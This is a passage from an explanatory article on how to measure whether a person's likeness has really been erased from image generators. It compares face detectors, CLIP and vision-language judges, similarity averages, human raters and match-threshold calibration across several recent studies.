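It is not always clear which denominator a study used. Lu and colleagues report 4.31% for MACE, but no whole number of pictures out of 2,500 gives that percentage, since 107 would be 4.28% and 108 would be 4.32%. They may have excluded pictures without a face. If so, their figure is not quite comparable with one from Farashah and colleagues, who included them.

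The better denominator depends on the claim. If someone types "Emma Stone" and gets an empty chair, the picture can't harm her, so it is fair to count it as a success. But it is no evidence that the generator would draw a different woman if it drew one. The detector may also miss a face that any human would see, especially in a sketch or an oil painting. Testers can deal with both problems by reporting the pictures with no detected face separately and looking through them.

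### CLIP scores and vision-language models

Some researchers use the CLIP score instead of a face test. CLIP is a model that computes embeddings for both images and texts, so that a picture and a caption that fits it end up close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, usually multiplied by 100. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) uses it as the only numerical measure of whether a celebrity has been erased. The paper's method, CARE, lowered the score for Bruce Lee from 30.77 to 18.42, for Marilyn Monroe from 27.70 to 17.73 and for Melania Trump from 29.80 to 21.90.

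These large drops show that the pictures fit the names much less well than before. But a CLIP score covers the whole picture. A stranger in a martial arts pose might still score fairly well for "Bruce Lee", while an empty street would score badly even if the generator could still draw his face.

The scale also has no natural cutoff below which a picture stops showing Bruce Lee. The unaltered generator scored 27.70 for Monroe and 31.96 for Anne Hathaway, so a score of 27 would be nearly normal for Monroe but a clear drop for Hathaway. A useful check would be to score pictures of another man against Bruce Lee's name. If they also scored about 18, the altered generator's pictures would fit Lee's name no better than a stranger's do.

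*Unlearn in Context* uses a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to rate how closely each picture resembles the erased person on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is called the GPT-Score, although the model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is not a GPT. Unlike the GIPHY detector, a vision-language model has no fixed list of names. But its answer may depend on the wording of the question, on clothes and background as well as the face, and on whether it learned what the person looks like. For a private individual, it would need reference photographs.

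The study also reports a second score, CLIP-i, which usually compares two images instead of an image and a text. The two judges gave conflicting results for several methods in a test with ten erased celebrities. Lower is better in the first two result columns, and higher is better in the last. AP, AGE and ACE are also fine-tuning methods.

| Method | CLIP-i, erased people | GPT-Score, erased people | GPT-Score, kept people |
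|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 60.59 | 4.48 | 31.42 |
| AGE | 60.68 | 18.84 | 6.98 |
| AP | 61.14 | 13.55 | 14.97 |
| ESD | 65.98 | 11.78 | 31.68 |
| ACE | 74.69 | 29.45 | 76.72 |

UCE ranks first and ACE last by both CLIP-i and the GPT-Score, but the two scores put the three methods in between in opposite order. AGE is almost as good as UCE by CLIP-i, but by the GPT-Score its pictures resemble the erased people about four times as much as UCE's do. Distortion may explain the difference. The last column shows that AGE badly damaged the pictures of people it was supposed to keep, so it probably distorted its pictures of erased people too. Distortion makes a picture less similar to almost any other image, which lowers CLIP-i even if the vision-language model can still find the person's features. Only human viewers could settle which score is more accurate.

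Farashah and colleagues found an even larger disagreement when they tested for nudity. On one set of pictures from an unaltered generator, FLUX.1-dev, a detector of exposed body parts called NudeNet flagged nudity in 67.90%. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, classified only 11.50% of the same pictures as sexual or nude. The two use different criteria, since LlavaGuard does not flag bare shoulders. But a reader who saw only one of the figures would not know how much the result depends on the detector.

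### The case for a shared judge

Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet had flagged clothed people, but they still used it for their main results so that readers could compare those results with earlier work. The GIPHY detector is useful for the same reason. It is also free to download and needs no human viewers, which matters because the tests are large. Farashah and colleagues compared seven methods at three settings each, with 2,750 pictures per setting, for a total of 57,750 pictures.

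Ranking methods also requires a less accurate detector than showing that nobody can recognise Emma Stone. If the detector misses one likeness in five for every method, all the methods look better than they are, but their order stays the same. If the same study reports that one method leaves 5% of pictures recognisable and another leaves 60%, the second is almost certainly worse, even if both figures are inaccurate.

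The argument is weaker if the detector makes different mistakes for different methods. Pictures without faces raise ESD's score but hardly raise UCE's, so the two scores don't mean the same thing even when one team tests both methods. An edit that slightly distorts faces could gain a similar advantage over one that replaces them with somebody else's clear face.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Lu and colleagues report that the detector recognised 93.88% of the unaltered generator's pictures of the 100 kept celebrities. Farashah and colleagues got 89.8% with the same version of Stable Diffusion, the same benchmark and the same number of pictures. Nothing had been erased in either case, so the gap of four percentage points must come from details of the set-up, such as the starting noise or the software version. A new method could appear to beat an older one by four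 points for the same reason if researchers copy the older method's results instead of running it again. Upman and colleagues copied the results for the methods they compared with CARE.

A shared judge can also go out of date. Farashah and colleagues suspect that NudeNet raised so many false alarms on FLUX because FLUX's pictures are sharper and have more realistic skin textures than those of the older Stable Diffusion. The GIPHY detector dates from 2019, and Lu and colleagues checked it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before using it on a newer generator, a tester would have to repeat that check and might get a different list of celebrities.

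## Similarity to photographs of the person

A celebrity classifier probably has no label for Jess Asato, but she could give a tester a few photographs of herself. A face recogniser could then compare them with the faces an altered generator produces, even if the recogniser had never processed a picture of her. The test works for anyone who has photographs of themselves. Researchers often use it for generators that take a photograph or a face embedding as input.

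They usually report one number, the average similarity score. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues calculate it for PIU, their method of redirecting a person in Arc2Face to a replacement face. They first average the embeddings of the target person's photographs into a single reference embedding, μ. They then generate n pictures and average the scores:

average similarity = (1/n) Σ cos(eⱼ, μ)

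Here eⱼ is the embedding of picture j. Across 50 people, the unaltered Arc2Face scored 0.78. PIU lowered the score to 0.31, while an adapted version of the closed-form edit UCE lowered it only to 0.59.

### What an average can hide

The average similarity score can be low even when a few pictures show the target person. Suppose an altered generator makes 100 pictures, and the face scores 0.10 against the target person in 95 of them and 0.70 in the other five. The average is 0.13. A second generator whose pictures all score 0.20 has a worse average, but the first is the greater problem for the target person because it has probably drawn them five times. In the photographs that Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues used, two faces with a score above 0.6 almost always belonged to the same person.

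Averaging over several people hides failures in the same way. In *T2VUnlearning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) erased five public figures, one at a time, from several video generators. On HunyuanVideo, the average similarity to the real person fell from 0.41 to 0.17, but Barack Obama's score fell from 0.49 to 0.09 and Joe Biden's only from 0.40 to 0.30. The starting score also matters, as it does with celebrity classifiers. The smaller CogVideoX-2B averaged only 0.26 before any erasure, which is lower than Biden's score on HunyuanVideo after erasure.

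Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues accept that average similarity is not enough, and they add a second measure. It assigns each picture to the person with the closest reference embedding and then computes

SRK = (share of kept people's pictures assigned correctly) / (share of erased people's pictures still assigned to them + 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero, but it also makes the score very sensitive to a single likeness. If the generator still draws all the kept people correctly, SRK is 100 when none of the erased person's pictures are assigned to that person, and drops to 20 when one in 25 is. UCE scored 1.00, which means its pictures of erased people were still closest to those people, even though their average similarity had fallen by a quarter. PIU scored 88.96.

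SRK alone doesn't show how close the faces came to the target person, and readers can't tell from the average alone whether a few came very close. A plot of all the scores would show both.

### Which pictures to compare

Many of these erasures start from a single photograph of the target person. A tester can compare faces generated after the erasure with that photograph, with other photographs of the person, or with pictures generated before the erasure. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, made all three comparisons using FastComposer, which generates a new portrait from a photograph and a text prompt. They also showed 54 participants 12 pairs of pictures, one from before the erasure and one from after, and asked whether the two showed the same person.

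These results are for generators from which five people had been erased. BIA is a competing method that edits the denoising network. The "simple edit" is an early version of IREU that changes the whole encoding of a photograph, not just the parts related to identity.

| Method | Photograph used in the erasure | Other photographs | Generator's earlier output | Judged the same person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
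| BIA | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 59.03% |
| Simple edit | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 11.81% |
| IREU | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.50% |

BIA's score more than doubled on photographs that the method had not used (the second column), and in most cases the participants still saw the same person. From the first column alone, BIA would seem to have worked fairly well. Someone who wants to misuse a generator can choose any photograph, so the second column is much more relevant, as it was when Chen and colleagues tested GUIDE.

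Nguyen and colleagues use only the third kind of comparison for SUGAR and the competing method GUIDE. The tester gives the same encoded photograph to the original and altered generators and compares the faces they produce. This isolates the effect of the edit from any flaws in the original likeness.

However, the comparison measures how much the face changed, and a changed face can still look like the target person. If the old picture scores a against a photograph of the person and the new one scores b, the geometry of the embeddings allows the two pictures to score as little as

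ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

against each other. With a and b both at 0.7, this is −0.02. Two good likenesses of someone could therefore in principle look like strangers to the software. That extreme is unlikely for real faces, given how developers train recognisers. But a claim that a person can no longer be generated is about the person, so it needs a comparison with real photographs.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers use different face recognisers. SUGAR and IREU use CurricularFace, while PIU and T2VUnlearning use ArcFace. A score of 0.3 from CurricularFace may not mean the same as 0.3 from ArcFace.

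### Being the same person and looking alike

A similarity score is often used to judge both whether a picture shows the target person and whether it looks like them. These two questions usually have the same answer, but identical twins are an exception. Suppose a developer erases one twin and the generator now draws the other. The picture shows somebody else, but a recogniser and most people would probably still match it to the erased twin, so the erasure would do little for that twin.

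Look-alikes raise a milder form of the same problem. If the generator now produces a different person who could pass for the target's sister, a colleague who sees the picture might still mistake the person in it for the target.

A similarity score can also be low when the person is easy to recognise, as in a caricature. A few exaggerated lines can be enough for almost anyone to recognise a politician, even though the proportions are wrong. A face recogniser may give the drawing a low score or fail to detect a face at all. If an altered generator produced a caricature for every request for a politician's portrait, its average similarity score could be low enough to suggest that he had been erased, even though every picture plainly depicted him.

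Face recognisers are built to tell whether two photographs show the same person. Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *PerFace* that their training treats all pairs of different people as dissimilar, even when the two look very alike. To measure the effect, they used software to put three people's faces onto the same head and asked annotators which of two results looked more like the third. On examples where all three annotators agreed, ArcFace matched their choice 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the seven existing recognisers reached 75.0%.

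Kumagai and colleagues then trained ArcFace further on human choices, which raised its agreement to 91.7%. So the gap comes largely from what developers train the software to do, rather than from a fundamental limit. The new version's agreement was lower, about 86%, when the test contained only faces it had not been trained on.

Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026), in *MYSTIQUE*, report a more extreme disagreement between ArcFace scores and human judgement. They compared tools that put a target person's face into a picture of somebody else. InSwapper scored 0.715 on ArcFace against photographs of the target person, higher than a real photograph of that person (0.677) and the researchers' own tool, MYSTIQUE (0.601). But raters who saw results from both tools chose MYSTIQUE's as the better likeness in 98% of trials. InSwapper had mostly kept the other person's jawline, which barely affected its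 ArcFace score but apparently mattered a lot to people.

An erasure method could fail in the opposite direction, by changing the features that matter most to the recogniser while leaving the person's jaw, hair and general look intact. The score would fall, but people who know her would still recognise her. Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) warn in *AlignFace* that an accurate verification model can make a privacy risk look smaller than it is when people still see a likeness.

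Which question matters more depends on why someone wants to be erased. Asato's complaint would be almost as strong if the woman in an abusive video were a look-alike whom everyone took for her. But for a tester who wants to know what the generator has retained about a person, a chance resemblance is not evidence. In both cases it helps to have human judges as well as a recogniser.

### What human judges can add

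Human judgements give some idea of what the scores mean. Shi, Zhang and Yang tested three methods, each with one and with five people erased, for a total of six results. Where the average similarity to the earlier output was 0.23 or lower, participants judged between 7% and 13% of the image pairs to show the same person. At 0.30 it was 28%, and at 0.43 it was 59%. Six results from one study can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that lowering an average from 0.2 to 0.1 may make no visible difference.

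The human study of SUGAR supports the same conclusion. With 20 people erased, GUIDE had an average similarity of −0.03 and SUGAR 0.29, so GUIDE appeared to be far better at erasing. Nguyen and colleagues then asked 60 participants to pick which of five pictures showed the same person as an original. For the erased people, participants did about equally badly with both methods. But GUIDE had also seriously damaged the faces of the people the generator was supposed to keep. Participants picked them correctly only 1.9% of the time with GUIDE, compared with 86% with SUGAR.

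The participants failed to find the erased person 80% to 100% of the time, depending on who had been erased. Choosing at random from five pictures would fail 80% of the time, so this is good evidence that few participants could recognise the erased people. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that there is no clear similarity score at which people stop seeing the same person.

Human judges make mistakes too. In the MYSTIQUE study, the raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some of the "same person" answers for IREU, which made up 12.50%, may be false matches. To check, a tester could show the same raters pairs of unrelated people and count how often they answer "same person". The raters should also not know which pictures come from the altered generator, since expecting to see a celebrity may make them more likely to see one.

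The choice of raters can also affect the result. Huang and colleagues asked 78 people which of two edited faces looked more like an original and analysed the answers of White and Asian participants. These participants were more sensitive to overall proportions and forehead height in faces from their own group, and to skin colour and cheek shape in faces from the other group. A panel with nobody from the target person's ethnic group may therefore miss a likeness that her family would notice, or see one where they would not.

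The choice of pictures matters just as much. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked. They compared the answers with the predictions of six neural networks that shared a design but had learned different tasks. On randomly chosen, front-facing synthetic faces, all six predicted the answers about equally well. On pairs chosen because the networks disagreed about them, some networks did clearly better than others, and all six fell further short of human judgement. An erasure test could likewise show raters the pictures on which two recognisers disagree most, rather than a random sample.

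Some people are also much better than others at comparing faces. Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for the police and courts, are trained to go through a face feature by feature and record what they find. They could explain why a borderline picture does or does not show the target person, so that others can check their reasoning. Super-recognisers, who have an unusually good natural ability to recognise faces, may be less able to explain a decision, but they could look through the many pictures in which the software found no match. Both groups can make mistakes, so a tester would still need to include some pictures with known answers.

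Friends and relatives of the target person have the advantage of knowing her face from every angle. They are the most relevant judges if the worry is that people who know her will believe a picture is real. The tester can spare them abusive images by showing them ordinary portraits.

### Tok's audit of Arc2Face

The most detailed erasure test of this kind comes from Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*. Tok wanted to know how the choice of replacement face affects the result. To find out, Tok trained a small adapter that changes the ArcFace embedding before it reaches the generator:

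A(x) = normalise(x + U(Dx))

Here x is the embedding of a photograph. D compresses its 512 numbers to eight, U expands those back to 512, and the final step rescales the result to length 1. Training moves the target person's embeddings towards the replacement and is meant to leave everyone else's unchanged. Arc2Face's own weights don't change, so this is at most suppression.

Tok deliberately chose difficult cases. Tok picked 30 people from the nearly 6,000 in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, whose three closest neighbours in ArcFace were the most similar to them. Tok then trained four adapters for each person, each with a different way of choosing the replacement face from those three neighbours: the nearest, the middle one, the least similar, or one picked at random.

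The test used six photographs of each person. Tok used three to train the adapter and generate pictures, and held back the other three as references for judging the results. It used eight different starting noises for each of the first three photographs, which produced 24 pictures of each target person, or 720 in total for each choice of replacement.

Tok set the threshold by comparing 23,856 pairs of photographs of different people and aiming for a false match rate just below 1%. A threshold of 0.1465 accepted 238 of the pairs (0.998%), and one more would have exceeded 1%. Tok fixed the threshold before testing any erasure, so it could not be adjusted afterwards to improve the results.

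| Replacement face | Average similarity to target person | Pictures re-identified as target person | Clean erasures | Re-identified by AdaFace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest | 0.87 | 51.94% | 9 of 30 | 49.52% |
| Random | 0.55 | 25.83% | 20 of 30 | 22.86% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 2.64% | 28 of 30 | 1.94% |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 0.00% | 30 of 30 | 0.00% |

An erasure is clean if none of the pictures with a detected face match the target person. With the nearest replacement, the generator still drew the target person about half the time, and two thirds of the source photographs gave at least one match in eight attempts. With the least similar replacement, it never drew the target person. Pictures of other people were recognised correctly about 89% of the time under all four choices, so the improvement did not make those pictures worse. Ruined faces do not explain the improvement either,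 because 710 of the 720 pictures made with the least similar replacement had a detectable face, and all 710 matched the replacement person.

Tok gives no re-identification rate for the unaltered generator, so it is hard to say how much of the original likeness remained after the nearest replacement. As a rough guide, the neighbours whom the adapter was supposed to preserve were recognised in about 80% of their pictures, compared with 98% for people chosen at random, probably because the neighbours are so easy to confuse with one another. If the target people were also recognised about 80% of the time before the erasure, the nearest replacement removed only about a third of the matches.

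The nearest replacement may also have done so badly because some of these "neighbours" are the same celebrity listed under two labels. Their average similarity to the target person was 0.87, and in PIU's photographs anything above 0.6 was almost always the same individual. The figures are not directly comparable, because Tok compared averages over several photographs, which tend to give higher scores than single pictures. Redirecting a person to herself would fail, but that failure would not be evidence about look-alikes. Looking at the 30 pairs of photographs would quickly show whether any are duplicates.

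### When a face passes the threshold but counts as gone

Under Tok's matching rule, a picture counts as the target person only if its score against her is at least 0.1465 and she is the closest match among seven people. The other six are her three neighbours and three people chosen at random.

Suppose a generated face scores 0.25 against the target person and 0.60 against the replacement. The score of 0.25 is well above the threshold for the target person, but the replacement's score is higher, so the target counts as erased under the rule. If the tester took the replacement off the list and nobody else scored above 0.25, the same picture would count as a failed erasure.

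This probably affected many of the pictures. With the least similar replacement, the median similarity to the target person was 0.23, so more than half of the faces in the 30 "clean" erasures would apparently still have passed the threshold on their own. Tok acknowledges that a face can go unmatched in this way even though its score is above the threshold.

The rule is still reasonable for these cases. The least similar replacements had an average similarity of 0.29 to the target people, so even a real photograph of the replacement person might pass the threshold. Without the second condition, a perfect replacement could count as a failure. Tok also repeated the comparison with a list of all 5,964 eligible people, and every detected face still matched the replacement. The result therefore doesn't depend on using a short list, but the list must include the replacement.

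But people who see a picture online have no list of candidates to choose from, and someone who knows the target person and has never seen the replacement may well think of the target person first. A tester can therefore report the share of generated pictures that pass the threshold without the second condition, and the share of real photographs of the replacement person that do. If the two shares are about the same, the choice of replacement can explain the likeness. If the generated pictures pass more often, they may still contain something of the target person's face.

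### A second recogniser

Tok's experiment used ArcFace at almost every stage, to supply the embeddings for Arc2Face, select the hard cases and the replacements, guide the adapter's training and evaluate the results. The adapter could in theory have learned to produce faces that ArcFace no longer matched to the target person but that any other recogniser would still match. Cheng and colleagues warn of a similar bias in face-swapping, where recognition scores favour tools trained with the same recogniser.

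Tok therefore ran the same pictures through AdaFace, a recogniser with a separate network and its own threshold. The re-identification rate was 49.52% with the nearest replacement and 0% with the least similar, close to ArcFace's results. Across all 120 combinations of target person and replacement, the two recognisers' rates correlated at 0.94 and differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the effect was not specific to ArcFace.

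PIU passed a similar check. On AdaFace, its average similarity to the erased people was again 0.31, and its SRK score was slightly higher than on ArcFace.

The recheck has limits. As Tok notes, the adapter and the choice of replacement were still defined using ArcFace, so the result may not carry over to generators that represent faces differently. AdaFace also used the same face detection and alignment as ArcFace, so both tests left out any face the detector missed. Like ArcFace, AdaFace was built to decide whether two pictures show the same person. In the PerFace test, the seven existing recognisers agreed with human judgements of likeness only 58% to 75% of the time, so adding a second recogniser does not replace asking people.

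### Choosing the replacement face

PIU's advice on replacements need not conflict with Tok's results, although Tok describes it as choosing a replacement by proximity. PIU recommends a similarity of only about 0.2, which makes its replacements less similar to the target person than Tok's least similar ones were on average. In PIU's photographs, the most similar picture of a different person typically scored about 0.25, so 0.2 is still close, but it is far below 0.87.

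PIU tried replacements at five levels of similarity to the person being erased, using 20 people. After erasure, the pictures' average similarity to the erased person was 0.29 with a replacement at 0.1, 0.39 at 0.2 and 0.46 at 0.3. The most distant replacement erased best, which agrees with Tok's finding. But it also shifted pictures of other people further from what they should have been than a replacement at 0.2 did. Tok did not see this side effect, but never tested a replacement that distant on average.

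PIU pushes the generator away from the target person while steering it toward the replacement. In a test on ten people, adding this push reduced the average similarity from 0.56 to about 0.30. A replacement that works for PIU might therefore not work for a method without the push. Tok tried to reproduce PIU from its published description and could not get a usable result, but says the reproduction may be at fault.

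Neither study solves the problem of whose face to use as the replacement. PIU took its replacements from a collection of celebrity photographs, and Tok also used real people. If a developer did this in a public generator, anyone who uploaded a photograph of the erased person and asked for a degrading picture would get one of somebody else, who may not know their face is being used. Tok warns against this in practice and recommends using an artificial face that identifies nobody, or the face of someone who has agreed to it. An artificial face can still happen to resemble a real person, so the developer should compare it with photographs of real people before using it.

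## Where to set the threshold for a match

A bank that lets customers log in with their face worries most about false matches, because a false match could let a thief into somebody's account. A false non-match usually only means the customer has to try again. Security systems therefore tend to use a high threshold. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to keep the false match rate (FMR) below a fixed limit and only then make the false non-match rate (FNMR) as low as possible.

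In an erasure test, missing a likeness is a worse error than reporting a false match. A false match only makes the erasure look slightly worse than it is, while every likeness the software misses counts as a success. A higher threshold causes more misses, so a threshold that would be cautious for a bank favors the developer whose erasure is being tested.

### The same generator at four thresholds

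In this invented example, each set of scores follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Compared with photographs of the target person, pictures of strangers score 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Other photographs of her score 0.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A developer has tried to erase her, but the altered generator still draws her every time, only with a weaker likeness. These pictures score 0.35 on average, again with a standard deviation of 0.12.

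The threshold for a given false match rate (FMR) is 0.05 + 0.07z, where 0.05 is the strangers' average score, 0.07 is the standard deviation of their scores, and z is how many standard deviations above the average the threshold must be for only the chosen share of strangers to score higher. For an FMR of 1%, z is 2.33 and the threshold is about 0.21.

| FMR | Threshold | Photographs of her that match | Degraded likenesses that match |
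|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.21 | 99.8% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27 | 99.1% | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.31 | 97.7% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 91.8% | 39% |

Every row uses the same generator and the same pictures, yet at the strictest threshold the developer could report that 61% of the pictures no longer match her. The problem is hard to spot from the column for photographs, because the software still recognises more than nine in ten of them.

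A low threshold has a drawback too, because it matches some strangers. At an FMR of 1%, a generator that had erased her perfectly would still produce about 10 matches in 1,000 pictures. But a tester can measure this background by running the same test on control people, and then allow for it. If 100 of the 1,000 pictures showed the degraded likeness and the rest showed strangers, the tester could expect about 96 matches, far more than the background. At the strictest threshold, the tester could expect about 39, and would have to look through the pictures that did not match to find the other 61.

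Lowering the threshold much further would help less. At an FMR of 10%, the software would match 96% of the degraded likenesses instead of 87%. But it would also produce about 100 chance matches per 1,000 pictures, and a few real likenesses could go unnoticed among them.

### From photographs to generated faces

Developers usually set thresholds using photographs, but an erasure test compares photographs with generated pictures. The scores could change because generated skin is often unnaturally smooth, or because the picture is a profile, an oil painting or a street scene in which the face is tiny.

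A fixed threshold can miss almost every true match when image quality drops. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that on heavily degraded images, a fixed threshold found only 0.6% to 1.7% of the people who were in the database. Every match was correct, which the paper attributes to "accepting almost nothing". In an erasure test, the same threshold would have counted more than 98% of the likenesses as successfully erased.

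The paper's alternative is to run ten recognisers and check whether they all pick the same person as the closest match. They rarely all agreed on the wrong person. Unanimous agreement could therefore help find likenesses that score below the threshold, although disagreement would not show that the likeness had gone.

Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, measured how well thresholds carry over between generated faces and photographs. With the EdgeFace recogniser, pairs of photographs of different people had an average similarity score of 0.015 in both photograph collections tested. Pairs of generated faces of different people averaged 0.107 in the FLUXSyn-ID collection and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE. A false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% required a threshold of 0.492 on FLUXSyn-ID and 0.640 on Syn-Multi-PIE.

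How well these thresholds worked on other image collections depended on the pictures. The FLUXSyn-ID threshold missed virtually no same-person pairs in a collection of carefully posed portrait photographs and produced very few false matches there, but on Syn-Multi-PIE it gave an FMR of 2.39%, about 24 times the intended rate. The Syn-Multi-PIE threshold missed 0.3% of same-person pairs among the posed portraits, but 28% in a collection of celebrity photographs taken in everyday conditions.

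These results show that a threshold for one generator may be wrong for another, but not whether it would be too high or too low in an erasure test. Apila compared generated faces with each other and photographs with each other, whereas an erasure test compares a generated face with a photograph. Generated faces of two different people may score higher because the generator tends to draw similar faces, but that would not necessarily bring either face closer to a photograph of the target person.

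Very strict thresholds seem to carry over least well between photographs and generated faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested 24 recognisers on 12 collections of generated faces and seven of photographs. On the two best generated collections, overall accuracy differed from the results on photographs by about three percentage points on average. The false non-match rate differed by about nine points at a false match rate of 1%, and by 24 points when the threshold allowed no false matches.

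In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) scored several generators with ArcFace, using about 300 people. They work for Phota Labs, whose product keeps a person's likeness consistent across generated pictures. Scores were lower on small faces. GPT-Image-2 averaged about 0.71 on larger faces but 0.56 on faces less than a tenth of the picture's height, and another generator, NB2, fell from 0.70 to 0.49. Repeated editing also lowered scores, with GPT-Image-2 falling from 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits.

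A tester who sees a low ArcFace score on a small face can't assume that the recogniser is at fault or that the person is absent. Phota's product, combined with a newer version of GPT-Image, averaged about 0.81 for both large and small faces. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that a small face can still score well if the likeness is good. GPT-Image-2 and NB2 may have scored lower on small faces because they drew them less accurately.

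### Calibrating on the unaltered generator

A tester can account for some of these differences by scoring the unaltered generator's pictures of the target person, made with the same prompts as the test. Those scores already reflect the effects of smooth skin, unusual poses and painted portraits. If they average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.12, 95% of the pictures would match at a threshold of 0.28.

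The damage from the edit would not. In the worked example, the software would miss 29% of the degraded likenesses at a threshold of 0.28, instead of the expected 5%. The tester can check for general damage by scoring likenesses of people the developer meant to keep, before and after the edit. If those scores also fall, the edit has probably distorted faces in general. If they don't, it may still have distorted only the target person's face.

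This method also makes it easier to claim that someone has been erased when the generator was very good at drawing her originally. The unaltered Arc2Face averaged 0.78 when Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues tested it. If its scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, a threshold that matched 95% of them would be about 0.58, and only 3% of the degraded likenesses in the example would match. It is safer to use the unaltered pictures to check that a threshold is not too high than to use them to set it.

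A human also has to remove the unaltered generator's pictures that don't look like the person before the check, preferably without seeing the scores. If a fifth of those pictures show somebody else, no sensible threshold will match 95% of them.

### Using the rate at which strangers match

Another approach is to choose how often strangers may match and work out the threshold from that. In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this to check whether a generator trained on photographs of patients with rare genetic diseases made pictures that were too close to real patients. They kept 957 photographs of 661 other patients out of the training data and measured how close each one was to the nearest training photograph of someone with the same disease. They then set the threshold so that a chosen share of these strangers matched.

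With ArcFace, 0.17% of the generated faces matched at the threshold where 1% of the real strangers did, and 2.78% matched at the 5% threshold. Two other recognisers gave similar results, but at different thresholds. For a 1% match rate among real strangers, the similarity threshold was 0.68 with ArcFace and 0.50 with LVFace. Using 0.60 for both would have matched more than 2% of the real strangers with ArcFace but fewer than 1% with LVFace. In *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, Razeghi (2026) makes the general point that a target false match rate does not correspond to one threshold across recognisers or collections of faces.

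The FaceKit thresholds are high partly because each face was compared with those of many patients with the same disease, which made a close match more likely. An erasure test that uses photographs of only one person would need its own calibration.

A threshold set using real strangers may also be too strict for generated pictures. The FaceKit team found that generated faces were easy to separate from real ones by their embeddings, so generated faces may match any photograph less often than real faces do, whoever they show. If so, a threshold that matches 1% of real strangers would match fewer than 1% of generated ones. The tester can avoid this by generating pictures of control people, scoring them against photographs of the target person, and choosing the threshold at which 1% of the generated pictures match.

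Many researchers skip calibration and copy a threshold from an earlier paper. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 tools that slightly alter faces in photographs to fool face recognition. Some of these tools try to stop the software from matching a photograph to the person in it, so a score below the threshold counts as a success, as it does in an erasure test. Ten of the 13 papers used the same four thresholds, one for each of four recognisers, and none explained where the numbers came from.

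The copied thresholds were supposed to give an FMR of 1%. They came fairly close, at 0.8% to 2.0%, when the software first cropped and aligned the faces. On whole photographs, which several of the papers had used, the FMR was 2.3% to 5.4%, probably because the pictures shared backgrounds and framing. For one recogniser, MobileFace, the right threshold was 0.288 for aligned faces and 0.402 for whole photographs. A developer who set the threshold on whole photographs and then tested aligned faces would make an erasure look more successful than it was.

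Averaging the reference photographs can cause a similar mismatch. Tok set the threshold on pairs of photographs but compared each generated face with the average embedding of three photographs. If the three have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another, their average embedding has a length of

√((1 + 2 × 0.6) / 3) ≈ 0.86

The similarity score divides by the length of the photographs' average embedding, which is 0.86 here. A generated face that scores 0.14 on average against the three photographs would score 0.14 / 0.86, or about 0.16, against their average. That crosses Tok's threshold of 0.1465, although the face has not changed. The mismatch between calibration and test makes the test harder for the developer to pass here, but it also means the real FMR may not be 1%. The calibration should use the same kind of average as the test.

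Strict thresholds also need a lot of data. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a study of removing identity information from image embeddings, aims for an FMR of one in 10,000 only if it has at least 10,000 different-person pairs. Even then, the threshold may depend on a single false match. The pairs are also not independent. Parlayıcı and colleagues made 124,750 pairs from 500 photographs, but they treat the sample size as 500 because each face appears in 499 pairs. Estimating an FMR of one in a million from data on that scale would be little more than a guess.

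### Match rates over a range of thresholds

Ren and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold. They report the match rate

R(τ) = (number of pictures with a score of at least τ) / (number of pictures)

for a range of thresholds τ, and plot it as a curve. The methods they compared looked much alike at low thresholds and differed most above 0.6.

They wanted the pictures to resemble the person, so high thresholds were the harder test, whereas an erasure is harder to pass at low thresholds. A developer who plotted the curve only from 0.5 upwards would leave out most of the degraded likenesses in the worked example.

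A curve can also reveal that two erasure methods fail in different ways. Suppose that every picture from method A looks a little like the target person, with an average score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Method B produces strangers in nine pictures out of ten, but the tenth is as good a likeness as a photograph. With the score distributions from the earlier example, the match rates would be:

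| Threshold | Method A | Method B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.21 | 96% | 11% |
| 0.40 | 2% | 9% |

Method B looks much better at a threshold of 0.21, and method A looks better at 0.40. A paper that reported results at only one of these thresholds would mislead readers, perhaps unintentionally. The clear likenesses from method B may well be the more serious problem for the target person, but she would also want to know that every picture from method A looks a little like her.

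Readers of the curve still have to decide which scores are high enough to count as a match. This is easier if the same plot includes a curve for generated pictures of control people and another for real photographs of the target person. If the altered generator's curve stays close to the control curve throughout, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If it lies well above the control curve, the software is still detecting some likeness, even if the developer's preferred threshold is too high to count it.

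### Choosing the threshold afterwards

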